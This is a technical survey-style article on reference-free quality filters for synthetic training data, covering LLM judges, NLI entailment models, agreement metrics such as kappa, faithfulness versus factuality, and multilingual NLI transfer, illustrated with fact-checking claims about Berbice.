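# Reference-free filters for machine-generated text: language-model judges and multilingual entailment models as quality gates

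## What it means to filter generated text without reference answers

Reference-free filters are automatic steps that keep or discard machine-generated text without comparing it with a trusted answer. Developers use them when a language model writes their training data or test questions, because the model can write far more than anyone can read. Most are either LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to score or label a text, or natural language inference (NLI) models, which are smaller classifiers that test whether one passage supports another.

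According to a sentence in the German Wikipedia, Berbice, once a Dutch colony in what is now Guyana, passed to Great Britain under the British-Dutch treaty of 1814. Chung, Cobo and Serna (2025), in *Beyond Translation*, gave sentences like this one to a language model and asked for short claims to train fact-checking systems. Asked for a claim that the sentence supports, the model wrote, in German, that "Berbice fell to Great Britain after the Treaty of 1814". Asked for a claim that the sentence refutes, it wrote that the treaty gave Berbice back to the Netherlands. A program that filters these claims has no reference answer to compare them with, so it must decide whether to keep each one from the claim itself, the Wikipedia sentence and the requested label. The second claim is false, but it is still a good item because the developers asked for a claim that the sentence refutes.

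The Wikipedia sentence is the source, the passage from which the model generated the claim. A reference would be a claim about Berbice that a person had written or approved, which the program could compare with the generated one. A filter can therefore read the source and still be reference-free. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025) make the same distinction in their survey, *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, but they use "context" to mean the source and anything else that may be used to compute a score.

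### Why there is usually no reference

Reference answers take a lot of work, because people have to write them and then someone has to check them. Even simple verdicts take many hours when there are thousands of items. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) spent about 200 person-hours marking some 5,000 machine-written comments on students' Python programs as valid or invalid, or two to three minutes per comment. At that pace, marking the 3.8 million claims that Chung and colleagues had left after their first round of filtering would take about 150,000 hours. Short claims are surely faster to mark than comments on code, but not by a factor of a thousand.

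Money would not solve the whole problem, because most writing tasks have many acceptable answers. Dozens of sentences about Berbice would do equally well, and a reference captures only one of them. *Referenceless Quality Estimation for Natural Language Generation* (2017) states that most word-overlap scores need at least four references per item to give reliable results. Human references can also be wrong, since people's summaries sometimes add things that are not in the source.

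Few people may be available to check generated text in languages other than English. Among the human-made fact-checking datasets that Chung and colleagues list, the Danish one has 6,407 claims and an Arabic one has 4,547. Machine translation of English data can supply more claims but introduces a lot of noise, so *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023) generates claims directly from evidence in the target language. This method produces data but does not establish its quality.

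Traditional automatic scores do not help here because they need references. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for translation, counts the word sequences that a candidate shares with one or more reference translations and penalises candidates that are too short. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar counts for comparing summaries with "ideal" human ones. These scores can also favour a false sentence over a true one. Suppose the reference is "Berbice fell to Great Britain after the Treaty of 1814". The true candidate "Berbice became British in 1814" shares two of its five words with the reference and scores 0.4. The false candidate "Berbice fell to the Netherlands after the Treaty of 1814" shares eight of its ten words (the second "the" does not count because the reference has only one) and scores 0.8. Longer word sequences and more references reduce this problem but do not remove it.

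Chung and colleagues run the same formulas against the source. In German, their supporting claims average 0.50 on one ROUGE score and their refuting claims 0.34. But these scores measure how much of the source's wording a claim reuses, and a claim can reuse nearly all of it while changing one crucial word.

Scores computed from the generated text alone have a different limitation. They can estimate fluency, for example from the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence, which helps catch garbled output. But both Berbice claims are ordinary sentences, and their wording doesn't show which one the source supports. A program has to compare each claim with the source to determine that.

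### Filter, metric and reward

Developers can use the same score as a filter, a metric or a reward, and a scoring error has different consequences in each use.

A filter accepts or rejects one item at a time. Accepting a bad claim puts a wrong label into the data. If the filter rejects a good claim, the developers can generate another, so little is lost unless it repeatedly rejects the same sort of claim.

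A metric averages scores over many items in order to rank systems. Random mistakes on single items partly cancel out, and systematic ones do not. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) contains a worked case with a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a system answers correctly with frequency θ, this judge will on average report

0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ).

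A system that is right half the time gets 60%, and a system that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24. This ranking depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on both systems; if it is more lenient with one, the ranking can flip. High agreement with human raters gives less protection than one would expect. In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which included rating-scale data, judge-human agreement of 0.90 on that data still left a high risk of finding a difference between two equally good systems. The risk fell to a normal level only when agreement exceeded 0.99.

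Success as a metric does not carry over to filtering, because a filter works on single segments. Large language models did well at ranking whole systems in the 2025 evaluation contest of WMT, the main machine translation conference, but older reference-based scores beat them on single segments (Lavie, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*).

Reward is the most demanding role for a score, because the generator is trained on it and tends to drift towards whatever scores well, including the judge's mistakes. Something similar happens without training when a system produces many candidates and submits the one with the best score. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, give this as one reason not to measure progress with reference-free scores. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025),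 in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that their own automatic ranking may favour systems that had used quality scores to choose among their outputs. For the same reason, dataset builders should avoid grading the kept items with the score that selected them.

### From source to kept set

In most filtering pipelines, developers collect sources, a generator writes candidates from each source, a filter scores every candidate, and a threshold determines which ones are kept. People then read a sample of the kept set. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite a framework that adds a refinement step and calls the pattern "generate-evaluate-filter-refine". They also warn that much of the scoring and filtering now depends on language models and brings in those models' biases.

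*Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a project on German law, uses a simple form of this filtering. One prompt generates questions and answers from a statute. A second prompt has a model review them against the statute text alone, and this reviewer can only discard candidates. It kept 23,905 of 31,777, about three quarters.

The threshold can be strict. *DKL* (2026), a project that teaches models the content of books, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This reduced one book's set from 425 pairs to 313 and another's from 2,269 to 1,554. The filter removed about 71% of the pairs that human readers had found ill-formed, but that figure doesn't show how many good pairs it also removed.

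Human spot checks in these pipelines tend to be small. Chung and colleagues had two team members rate ten claims per class for each version of the prompt, and they revised the prompts until the ratings were above 4 out of 5. This is a sensible way to improve a prompt but a very weak estimate of quality. Even if a random sample of ten contains no bad claims, the true share of bad claims could be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound). For *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, a clinician read 60 synthetic items and found factual errors in six. Two LLM judges each caught three of the six. Missing half the errors is worrying, but with so few errors, the result is statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

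A spot check should also include discarded items, because otherwise nobody will notice what the filter wrongly rejects. In *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for document retrieval, eight researchers judged 480 items from two filtering stages, half of which had passed the filter and half of which had failed.

### False accepts, false rejects and kappa

A false accept is a bad item that the filter keeps, and a false reject is a good item that it discards. The more familiar terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous in this field because it has no convention for which outcome is positive. In *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026), which describes a method for stopping bad generations early, a false positive is a good solution that the filter rejects. For Jain and colleagues, "positive" means valid, so a false positive is a bad comment that the judge accepts.

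The *RARE* check found 20 false accepts and 110 false rejects among 480 items. The reported false-accept rate of 4.2% is a share of all 480 items, but benchmark users should care more about the 240 items that were kept, of which 8.3% were bad. Of the 240 discarded items, 110 were fine. The *RARE* team accepted this tradeoff deliberately, because a flawed question in a benchmark corrupts every result that depends on it, while a missing good question does little harm.

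Agreement with human raters is the usual summary of a filter's quality, and on its own it can be close to meaningless. Take 100 claims of which, according to human raters, 90 are good. A judge that passes everything agrees with the humans 90% of the time and filters nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random, each at their usual rate. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several raters.) The humans call 90% of the claims good and the judge calls 100% good, so p_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is 0. The table compares this judge with two invented ones that don't call every claim good.

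| Judge | False accepts | False rejects | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 10 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 92% | 0.56 |
| Strict | 0 | 15 | 85% | 0.50 |

The balanced judge beats the useless one by only two points on agreement, but kappa separates them more clearly. The strict judge has the lowest agreement, yet none of the 75 claims it accepts are bad, so it is probably the best choice for a test set. Kappa ranks it second because it weights both kinds of error equally.

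Real judges can perform much like the one in the first row. Jain and colleagues tested 14 models as judges of the Python comments, of which about 7.5% were invalid. Most of the models passed more than 96% of the valid comments and caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the humans 91% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that passes everything, and would lower the share of bad comments only from 7.5% to 6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed just 83.8% of the valid ones. It would agree with the humans less often, roughly 82% of the time, but only about 4.3% of the comments it passed would be bad.

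*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 judges, including the frontier models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper is right to warn that raw agreement can overstate reliability, but the size of the gap is somewhat suspect. It implies chance agreement of about 71%, which is implausibly high for labels that the paper describes as balanced between one answer, the other and a tie. Part of the gap is probably due to the agreement figure leaving out comparisons that humans called a tie.

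Kappa can also fall when bad items become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. This matters for filters because bad items are often rare. If one claim in 100 is bad instead of ten, and the balanced judge errs at the same rates as before, its kappa falls from 0.56 to 0.19. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out of its main results for this reason. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues instead for averaging the share of good items that a judge passes and the share of bad items that it catches. By that measure, the strict judge scores higher than the balanced one, 0.92 to 0.78.

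No single number is enough, so it is better to report the two error rates separately. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates them from a small human-labeled set by counting the shares of bad and good items that the judge accepts. The share for bad items can be hard to estimate precisely, because a random sample of 100 claims may contain only ten bad ones.

### From translation confidence to prompted judges

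Scoring without references began as a translation problem. Speech recognition researchers already had methods for estimating which words a system had got wrong, and *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004) is the best-known early study of the same idea for translated text. By 2010 researchers were filtering out bad translations by setting thresholds on such scores. The approach became known as "quality estimation", and Lucia Specia and Radu Soricut organised the first shared task on it in 2012, according to Machine Translate's *Quality estimation*, which also lists filtering training data as one of its uses.

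Reference-free scoring of other kinds of text came later. The 2017 work on referenceless quality estimation trained a recurrent neural network to score a sentence by comparing it only with the structured meaning it was supposed to express. Many such systems still depended on people because they learned from human ratings. Ito and colleagues make this point about the whole field, noting that reference-free methods still have costs. They also describe a comparison of data filters in which COMET-QE, a translation score trained on human ratings, was good at detecting wrong word order but poor at detecting numbers that did not match the source. That weakness is relevant to claims full of dates.

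Other researchers tested the correspondence between text and source more directly. Some generated questions and checked whether the text and the source yielded the same answers, and others used NLI models to look for contradictions. In 2023, MT-Bench and G-Eval made the prompted judge popular. It appeals to developers because they can describe the criterion in a sentence or two and need no training data. Ito and colleagues class this method as "peer evaluation", in which one text generator grades another, and note that small changes to the prompt can change the verdict. Early judges preferred long answers, but this preference may be fading, since Norman and colleagues found almost none in their 21 models, though they tried only one prompt.

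In 2025, WMT merged its contest for reference-based metrics with its contest for quality estimation. The title of Lavie's findings paper ends with "References Still Help".

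## What the filter should detect: support, truth and claim quality

A filter can catch only the faults its developers have defined. In fact-checking data, the most serious fault is a mismatch between a claim and its source. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) devised a simple test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. An evaluator puts "according to the source" in front of the sentence and asks whether the result is correct. A sentence that passes is called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS.

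More exactly, a sentence s is attributable to a source P at time t if s is a standalone proposition and a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", reading s as of t. A standalone proposition is a declarative sentence that people can interpret once they know the time. The time matters for sentences like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which was false in 2010 and is true now. "He was 25 years old" doesn't stand alone, so the annotator instead judges the paraphrase "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If the meaning is too unclear to paraphrase, the sentence fails.

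Annotators applied the test in two steps. They first decided whether they could understand the generated text without seeing the source, then compared it with the source. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the source was crucial, because people who can see it tend to forgive gaps in the text. In the second step, misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail was enough to fail a text. Chung and colleagues' model, by contrast, rates how self-contained a claim is in the same response in which it writes the claim, with the source in the prompt.

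### Faithfulness and factuality

A claim that passes the test is faithful, but it may still be false, because the source may be wrong. All four combinations are possible:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Berbice fell to Great Britain after the Treaty of 1814 | Berbice fell to Great Britain in 1841 (from a source that misprints the year) |
| Unfaithful | The Nevado del Huila is the highest point of Colombia's Cordillera Central | The treaty of 1814 gave Berbice back to the Netherlands |

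The claim about the Nevado del Huila comes from the Spanish part of Chung and colleagues' dataset. It is true, but the source states only that the summit is the highest point of three Colombian departments and doesn't mention the Cordillera Central.

A filter that compares claims with sources cannot catch the misprinted year, and for fact-checking data it shouldn't. The data is meant to teach a model to compare a claim with the evidence, so the 1841 claim is a correct example of a supported one. Rashkin and colleagues also deliberately exclude truth from their test and treat source quality as a separate matter.

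LLM judges can mix up the two criteria if the prompt is unclear. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both as formulas. Let a be a generated answer, R the text with which a judge compares it, and c any single claim within a. The answer is unfaithful if

some c in a is not entailed by R,

and it is factually incorrect if

R contradicts some c in a, or some c in a is a specific factual claim and untrue.

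The formulas differ on an answer that adds something true that R doesn't contain. To find out how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers to general questions. R was a short reference answer, so this was not a test of reference-free filters, but the confusion between support and truth is the same. With a prompt about faithfulness, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the 499 answers that the human annotator had accepted. With a prompt about factual correctness, it flagged 76. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 84 with the first prompt and 54 with the second, so the two strong models interpreted the first prompt very differently. An NLI model flagged 468 of the 499, no doubt partly because a reference of a word or two can hardly entail a full sentence.

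These errors come from using a test of faithfulness to measure truth. A filter meant to check support risks the opposite mistake, because a judge may pass the claim about the Cordillera Central based on what it learned in training. Chung and colleagues guard against this by telling the model to judge support "independently of actual veracity of the claim".

### Contradicted, not supported, undecided

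NLI uses three labels. *Entailed Between the Lines* (2025) gives the usual definitions: a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, contradicts it if the hypothesis is definitely incorrect, and is neutral otherwise. The early textual entailment contests tested only whether one text entailed another, and the fourth and fifth added contradiction, according to *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019). Fact-checking datasets use the same scheme under other names. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators label 185,445 claims as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info", and Chung and colleagues call their classes "supports", "refutes" and "not-info".

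"Not supported" covers two of the three labels, because it includes both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it leaves open. A prompt can easily fail to distinguish them. To obtain refuting claims, Chung and colleagues asked for a "short and falsified claim", but the rest of the prompt requires only that the source sentence does not support it. When they asked instead for an unverifiable claim about Berbice, the model wrote that there had been more Dutch settlements than British ones before the handover. The source leaves this open, so the claim would also have met the requirements for a refuting claim, apart from the word "falsified".

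The prompt also has the model classify its own claim as "not supported" (C0), "supported" (C1) or "not verifiable" (C2). Every unverifiable claim is also unsupported, so both C0 and C2 are correct for the claim about settlements. But the paper describes C0 as the category for claims that the source contradicts. A filter that keeps C0 claims as contradicted ones may therefore let unverifiable claims through.

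Older methods for writing refuted claims often had the same problem. In *Generating Scientific Claims for Zero-Shot Scientific Fact Checking*, Wright, Wadden and colleagues (2022) negated biomedical claims by swapping one term for a related term from a medical database, then choosing the candidate that an NLI model rated as most contradictory. Annotators found 93 of 100 results readable. Given the original claim, they judged only 15 of those definitely false, 75 possibly true and three definitely true. This is unsurprising, since a statement about one drug rarely rules out the same statement about another. A current language model would probably do much better, but only if the prompt asks for a contradiction.

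*MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for checking text against documents, merges contradicted and undecided claims into "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its test data. Researchers often call the contradicted claims "intrinsic" hallucinations and the undecided ones "extrinsic", as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) does. Two labels are enough to screen summaries, where both kinds of claim are faults. But a filter with two labels cannot check a claim that the source is meant to contradict, because it gives the same verdict whether the source contradicts the claim or leaves it open. A fact-checker trained on claims filtered this way could learn to treat missing evidence as disproof.

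### Other qualities of a good claim

A claim with the right label can still be useless. Developers usually also want claims to be self-contained, objective, grammatical and informative, and a claim can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the others.

| Quality | Requirement | Claim that fails on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained | People can understand the claim without the source | It fell to Great Britain under the treaty of 1814 |
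| Objective | The claim is about a fact and not a matter of taste | Berbice has the loveliest coast in South America (from a travel guide with that opinion) |
| Grammatical | The claim is a well-formed sentence | Berbice fall to Great Britain after Treaty of 1814 |
| Informative | The claim is worth checking | Berbice existed in 1814 |

The source supports all four of these claims, so a perfect test of support would pass them. Conversely, the claim that the treaty gave Berbice back to the Netherlands has all four qualities, but the source does not support it.

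These words need definitions, which prompts often lack. Chung and colleagues ask the model to rate a claim's objectivity from 1 to 5 without defining "objective". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) defines self-containedness more clearly, requiring that people can understand the claim on its own and that it keeps the meaning it had in context. The second requirement is easier to overlook. One of Wright and colleagues' sources states that *experimental models* of OA (osteoarthritis) are associated with joint damage and pain comparable to clinical OA. The generated claim leaves out the models and attributes the damage and pain to OA itself, which turns a finding about laboratory methods into something close to a truism. The annotators still accepted the claim as interpretable on its own and gave it 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, which seems generous.

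Wright and colleagues rated each claim's fluency from 1 to 3 and its faithfulness from 1 to 5, and judged whether it stood alone and whether it was about a single thing. An acceptable claim needed more than 1 for fluency, more than 3 for faithfulness and a yes on both other points. The better of their two generators did fairly well on each measure, with an average faithfulness of 4.15 and 84% of its readable claims standing alone, but only 69 of its 156 claims (44%) met all four conditions. For the other generator, 111 of 893 claims did.

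Fluency is the least informative of these measures for modern generators. *Peerify* (2026) extracts claims from peer reviews and uses o4-mini to rate them. The claims Qwen3-4b extracted scored 0.93 for fluency but only 0.52 for standing alone, because extracted claims can contain phrases like "the method" that are unclear without the review.

### The argument for entailment as the test

Of all these properties, support is the one that developers most often check with NLI models. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

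1. A faithful text says only what its source supports.
2. A source supports whatever a careful reader would infer from it.
3. Entailment labels record what careful readers infer.

If all three hold, a text is faithful exactly when "entailment" is the correct label. Each holds for plain paraphrases but can fail for other kinds of text.

Premise 1 is nearly a definition, but it assumes that people agree on what a text says, and they might not when numbers are rounded. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the three films of "The Lord of the Rings" last 178, 179 and 201 minutes, or 558 in total. Suppose a generated claim gives the trilogy's length as nine hours. This is fine as a round number, but as an exact figure it is 18 minutes short and contradicts the source. Developers can settle this by adding a rule to a judge's prompt, for example that a claim may round to the nearest hour. An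 ordinary NLI model can't be given such a rule, so how it treats rounding depends on its training data.

A text can also suggest more than it states. Another of Wright and colleagues' sources states that chemicals that often trigger symptoms "include" scented products, exhaust fumes, cleaning agents and others, but the corresponding claim is that these chemicals "are" scented products. Annotators gave the claim full marks for faithfulness, although anyone who saw only the claim would conclude that scented products were the only such chemicals.

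Premise 2 has the same difficulty on the source side. *One Sentence, Two Embeddings* (2025) reprints an example from the dataset behind *Entailed Between the Lines*, in which Diane asks Sophie whether she would like to go to a party and Sophie answers, "I am too tired." The dataset counts it as an entailment that Sophie would prefer not to go. Most people would agree, although her words don't strictly rule out wanting to go. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to make no assumptions beyond what the text conveys, but it is unclear whether this inference is such an assumption.

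Background knowledge causes more trouble, because careful readers don't all know the same things. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) discuss an article reporting that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore "a green jacket" in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary's claim that he won the Masters Tournament six times follows only if the reader knows that the winner gets a green jacket. Ding and colleagues criticise the AIS test for relying on a "generic hearer" when real annotators differ in culture and expertise, and Rashkin and colleagues concede that such differences affect judgments.

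The older definition of textual entailment allows common knowledge. According to *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), annotators could assume that a company has a CEO or that the president of a country is also a citizen of it. But there is no obvious line between those assumptions and the knowledge needed in the green jacket example. It is equally unclear whether the treaty sentence supports the claim that Great Britain gained territory in South America, because the inference requires knowing where Berbice is.

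Ding and colleagues deal with this by adding a label, "out-dependent", for sentences that the document entails only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the 2,044 summary sentences in their dataset fell into this class. 61% had explicit support, meaning that the document contained an equivalent for every event, relation and state in the sentence, and 13% followed from the document less directly. Language models prompted with these definitions mostly classified the out-dependent sentences as faithful, so developers who want a strict filter can't rely on the definitions alone.

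Premise 2 also doesn't specify how sure the reader has to be. The older definition requires only that a person would infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true", while the one in *Entailed Between the Lines* requires it to be "definitely correct". An example in the appendix of *MiniCheck* falls between the two. The claim states that a woman "lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge". The passage mentions only that the couple lived there after the marriage, so they may have married elsewhere. The appendix calls it reasonable to suppose that they married in Spean Bridge, but the passage doesn't establish this with the certainty that the strict definition requires.

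This example comes from a check in which three of the paper's authors independently labelled 80 pairs of claims and documents as supported or unsupported. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.51 on the half that paired human-written claims with documents GPT-4 had written for them, and 0.70 on the half that paired human-written documents with generated claims. The second type is closer to claims generated from Wikipedia, so the higher agreement is encouraging, but with only 40 pairs of each type, the difference could easily be due to chance. Thorne and colleagues' annotators reached a similar kappa of 0.68 with three labels.

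These figures count against premise 3, because a single label cannot record what careful readers infer when they disagree. The standard training sets also contain few implied entailments, such as Sophie's wish to stay at home. *Entailed Between the Lines* estimates that they make up only 9.3% of SNLI and 3.7% of MNLI, two of the largest English NLI datasets. A model trained on these datasets therefore has little opportunity to learn such inferences.

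Vague comparatives are a further problem for premise 3. Everyone would infer from the running times above that the third film is longer than the second, but whether a difference of 22 minutes, or 12%, makes it "much longer" is a matter of opinion. This particularly affects Chung and colleagues' data because they prompted for comparisons. One of their not-info claims is that the division of Tolkien's Elves "may have been more profound than that of other fictional divided peoples". Neutral is the correct label, but it would be correct for almost any source, since there is no scale for profundity and "may have been" rules out very little. The claim about the Cordillera Central has the same label, but an atlas would settle it. Because an entailment test gives both kinds of claim the same label, a filter needs a separate check for claims that no evidence could decide.

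Entailment is a good test for claims that restate their source but an uncertain one for claims that need an inference. This uncertainty matters less for a filter, because developers can use a strict definition of entailment, discard doubtful claims and generate replacements. However, the claims they keep will be closer to the wording of their sources.

### The conjunctive rule and atomic claims

Much of the Spean Bridge claim is not in dispute. The passage makes clear that the woman married Ballard and that they lived in Spean Bridge, and only the place of the wedding is in doubt. The usual convention is that this is enough to make the whole claim unsupported. Rashkin and colleagues state that a text fails if even one span of it fails, and the guidelines for textual entailment similarly reject a hypothesis with any part that annotators cannot infer. This is the conjunctive rule. For a text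 with parts c₁ to cₙ,

text is faithful = (source supports c₁) and (source supports c₂) and … and (source supports cₙ).

Whether human raters apply the rule this strictly is another matter.

With three labels, a single contradicted part makes the whole claim contradicted, even if the source leaves other parts open. If no part is contradicted but at least one is open, the claim is normally undecided. For example, Chung and colleagues' refuting claim about Tolkien is that the Elves "are not sundered but united by common ancestry". The source describes the Elves as a sundered people, which contradicts the first half. It doesn't mention their ancestry, but the claim is still a valid refuting one.

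To apply the rule, many systems first split a text into atomic claims, each of which makes exactly one checkable assertion. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a one-sentence summary of an interview says that some airlines argue they can't control things like the weather or labor problems, but that experts disagree. The sentence contains four atomic claims: airlines make the argument about weather, airlines make it about labor, experts disagree about weather, and experts disagree about labor. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labor. The claim that experts disagree about weather is therefore unsupported, and so is the sentence. A filter that judged the sentence as a whole could easily miss this.

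Splitting a text into atomic claims makes a filter stricter, even on texts that are fully supported. If a filter wrongly rejects 5% of supported atomic claims and its errors are independent, it will reject 19% of fully supported texts with four parts (1 − 0.95⁴). *MiniCheck* cites short biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 atomic claims. At 26 parts, the same filter would reject 74% of fully supported texts. Long texts therefore need either a very accurate filter or a more lenient rule, such as a minimum share of supported parts. The problem is smaller for Chung and colleagues' claims, which average between 10 and 16 words, but even these can have several parts. For example, the claim that the Nevado del Huila is divided between Huila, Tolima and Cauca has at least three.

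It is also unclear where to stop splitting. In an example from *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into one claim per state, but the claim about California could be divided again into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Under the conjunctive rule, these trivial claims don't change the correct verdict, since the source supports them whenever it supports the original, but they give the filter more chances to make a mistake. The paper leaves atomicity out of its evaluation for this reason and because earlier studies found that it does not consistently improve fact-checking. In *MiniCheck*, splitting also had mixed effects, changing the average balanced accuracy of eight checkers by between −3.3 and +1.2 percentage points.

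Splitting can also lose information. "Berbice fell to Great Britain because of the treaty" claims that Berbice fell to Great Britain, that there was a treaty, and that the treaty caused the fall. If the splitter produces only the first two claims, the filter can pass the sentence without checking the third.

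## Natural language inference models as tests of support

An NLI model gives a probability for each of three labels: entailment, neutral and contradiction. To use one as a filter, developers enter the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. A good model should give nearly all the probability to entailment when the premise is the Wikipedia sentence about the treaty of 1814 and the hypothesis is that Berbice fell to Great Britain.

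The program splits both texts into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and joins them into one sequence with a marker between them. An encoder, which is a neural network, then processes the whole sequence at once and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each token's numbers depend on all the other tokens, so the network can match "fell to Great Britain" in the claim with "passed to Great Britain" in the source. A small final layer turns the result into three scores called logits, one per label.

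### From logits to a decision

Logits can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

p(label) = exp(logit of that label) / (sum of exp(logit) over the three labels)

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for contradiction. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, 9.41, gives probabilities of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04 (which total 1.01 because of rounding). Whether the filter keeps the claim depends on the decision rule. The table compares this case with two others.

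| Logits | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Top label | Entailment above 0.5 | Entailment above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 | keep | keep | discard |
| 1.0, 0.9, −0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | keep | discard | discard |
| 4.0, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | keep | keep | keep |

Taking the top label is the most lenient rule, because with three labels entailment can rank first with a probability just over one third. In the second row, entailment has a probability below one half, but the rule still keeps the claim. The 0.9 threshold also discards the first claim, which would need an entailment logit of about 2.9 to pass.

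### Three labels or two

Some checkers merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, "unsupported", by adding their probabilities. Choosing the more probable of the two resulting labels gives the same decisions as a 0.5 threshold on entailment. In the second row of the table, for example, "unsupported" has a probability of 0.55, which is higher than that of entailment.

Two labels are enough to test whether a source supports a summary or claim, but fact-checkers sometimes need a third, contradiction, to tell refuted claims from undecided ones. *FacTeR-Check* (Martín, Huertas-García and colleagues, 2021) matches new claims against a database of known hoaxes and treats a claim as false if it entails a hoax with a probability above a threshold. A post that denies a hoax shares its subject and many of its words, and the contradiction label lets the system recognise the post as a denial.

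Labels other than entailment add little when the only question is whether a text is supported. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of a summary checker trained with access to different NLI labels. With the best NLI model, balanced accuracy was 74.4% using entailment alone and 74.0% using all three labels. With two other NLI models, adding contradiction raised accuracy by at most one point.

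The neutral or "not-info" label, for claims with too little evidence, can be the hardest to get right. AIDAM, a small fact-checking project, trained a three-label model on real-world claims and tested it on 500 others, supplying the correct evidence each time. The model recognised 77% of the supported claims and 76% of the refuted ones, but only 47% of the neutral ones. An earlier version recognised just 15% of the neutral claims, yet had almost the same overall accuracy (72.2% against 72.0%). Anyone who wants to filter "not-info" claims therefore needs the accuracy on each label, because overall accuracy may not reveal that a model rarely recognises them.

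### How a model becomes multilingual

Most labelled NLI data is in English. A multilingual model begins with an encoder that has learned from unlabelled text in many languages and tends to represent sentences with the same meaning in similar ways. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on labelled pairs. If the representations are similar enough, what the classifier learns from English pairs also works in languages for which it had no labelled pairs, an effect called zero-shot transfer.

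Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) built the standard test of such transfer, *XNLI*. They took 250 sentences from each of ten English sources and had crowd workers write three hypotheses for each sentence, one per label. Four other workers relabelled every pair. Professional translators then translated the 7,500 pairs into 14 other languages, including French, German, Swahili and Urdu, working on premises and hypotheses separately so that they wouldn't add context from one to the other. The team copied the English labels to the translated pairs.

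Conneau and colleagues compared three ways to handle a new language. Developers can machine-translate the training data and train a classifier for each language, translate each test item into English, or train an encoder for the new language to imitate the English one. Translating the test items worked best, with 70.4% accuracy in French and 61.8% in Swahili, compared with 67.7% and 55.7% for the imitating encoders. But it requires translating every item, which takes a lot of computation when a filter has millions of claims to check.

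A later model, Laurer's *mDeBERTa-v3-base-xnli-multilingual-nli-2mil7*, is free and small by today's standards, with a 558 MB weights file. According to cnb.cool's copy of the model card, Microsoft trained its encoder, mDeBERTa-v3-base, on text in 100 languages. Laurer fine-tuned it on 3,287,280 pairs. Most come from five English datasets, including MultiNLI and an NLI version of FEVER, which he machine-translated into 26 languages at 105,000 pairs per language. He added an equally large English sample and the professionally translated development set of XNLI. He also mixed languages within some pairs, such as a German premise with an English hypothesis, so that users can check a claim in one language against a source in another.

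Laurer left Bulgarian, Greek and Thai out of the fine-tuning data to measure zero-shot transfer. The card gives these accuracies on XNLI:

| Language | Labelled pairs in fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | yes | 87.1% |
| Spanish | yes | 83.2% |
| German | yes | 82.4% |
| Bulgarian | no | 82.2% |
| Greek | no | 80.9% |
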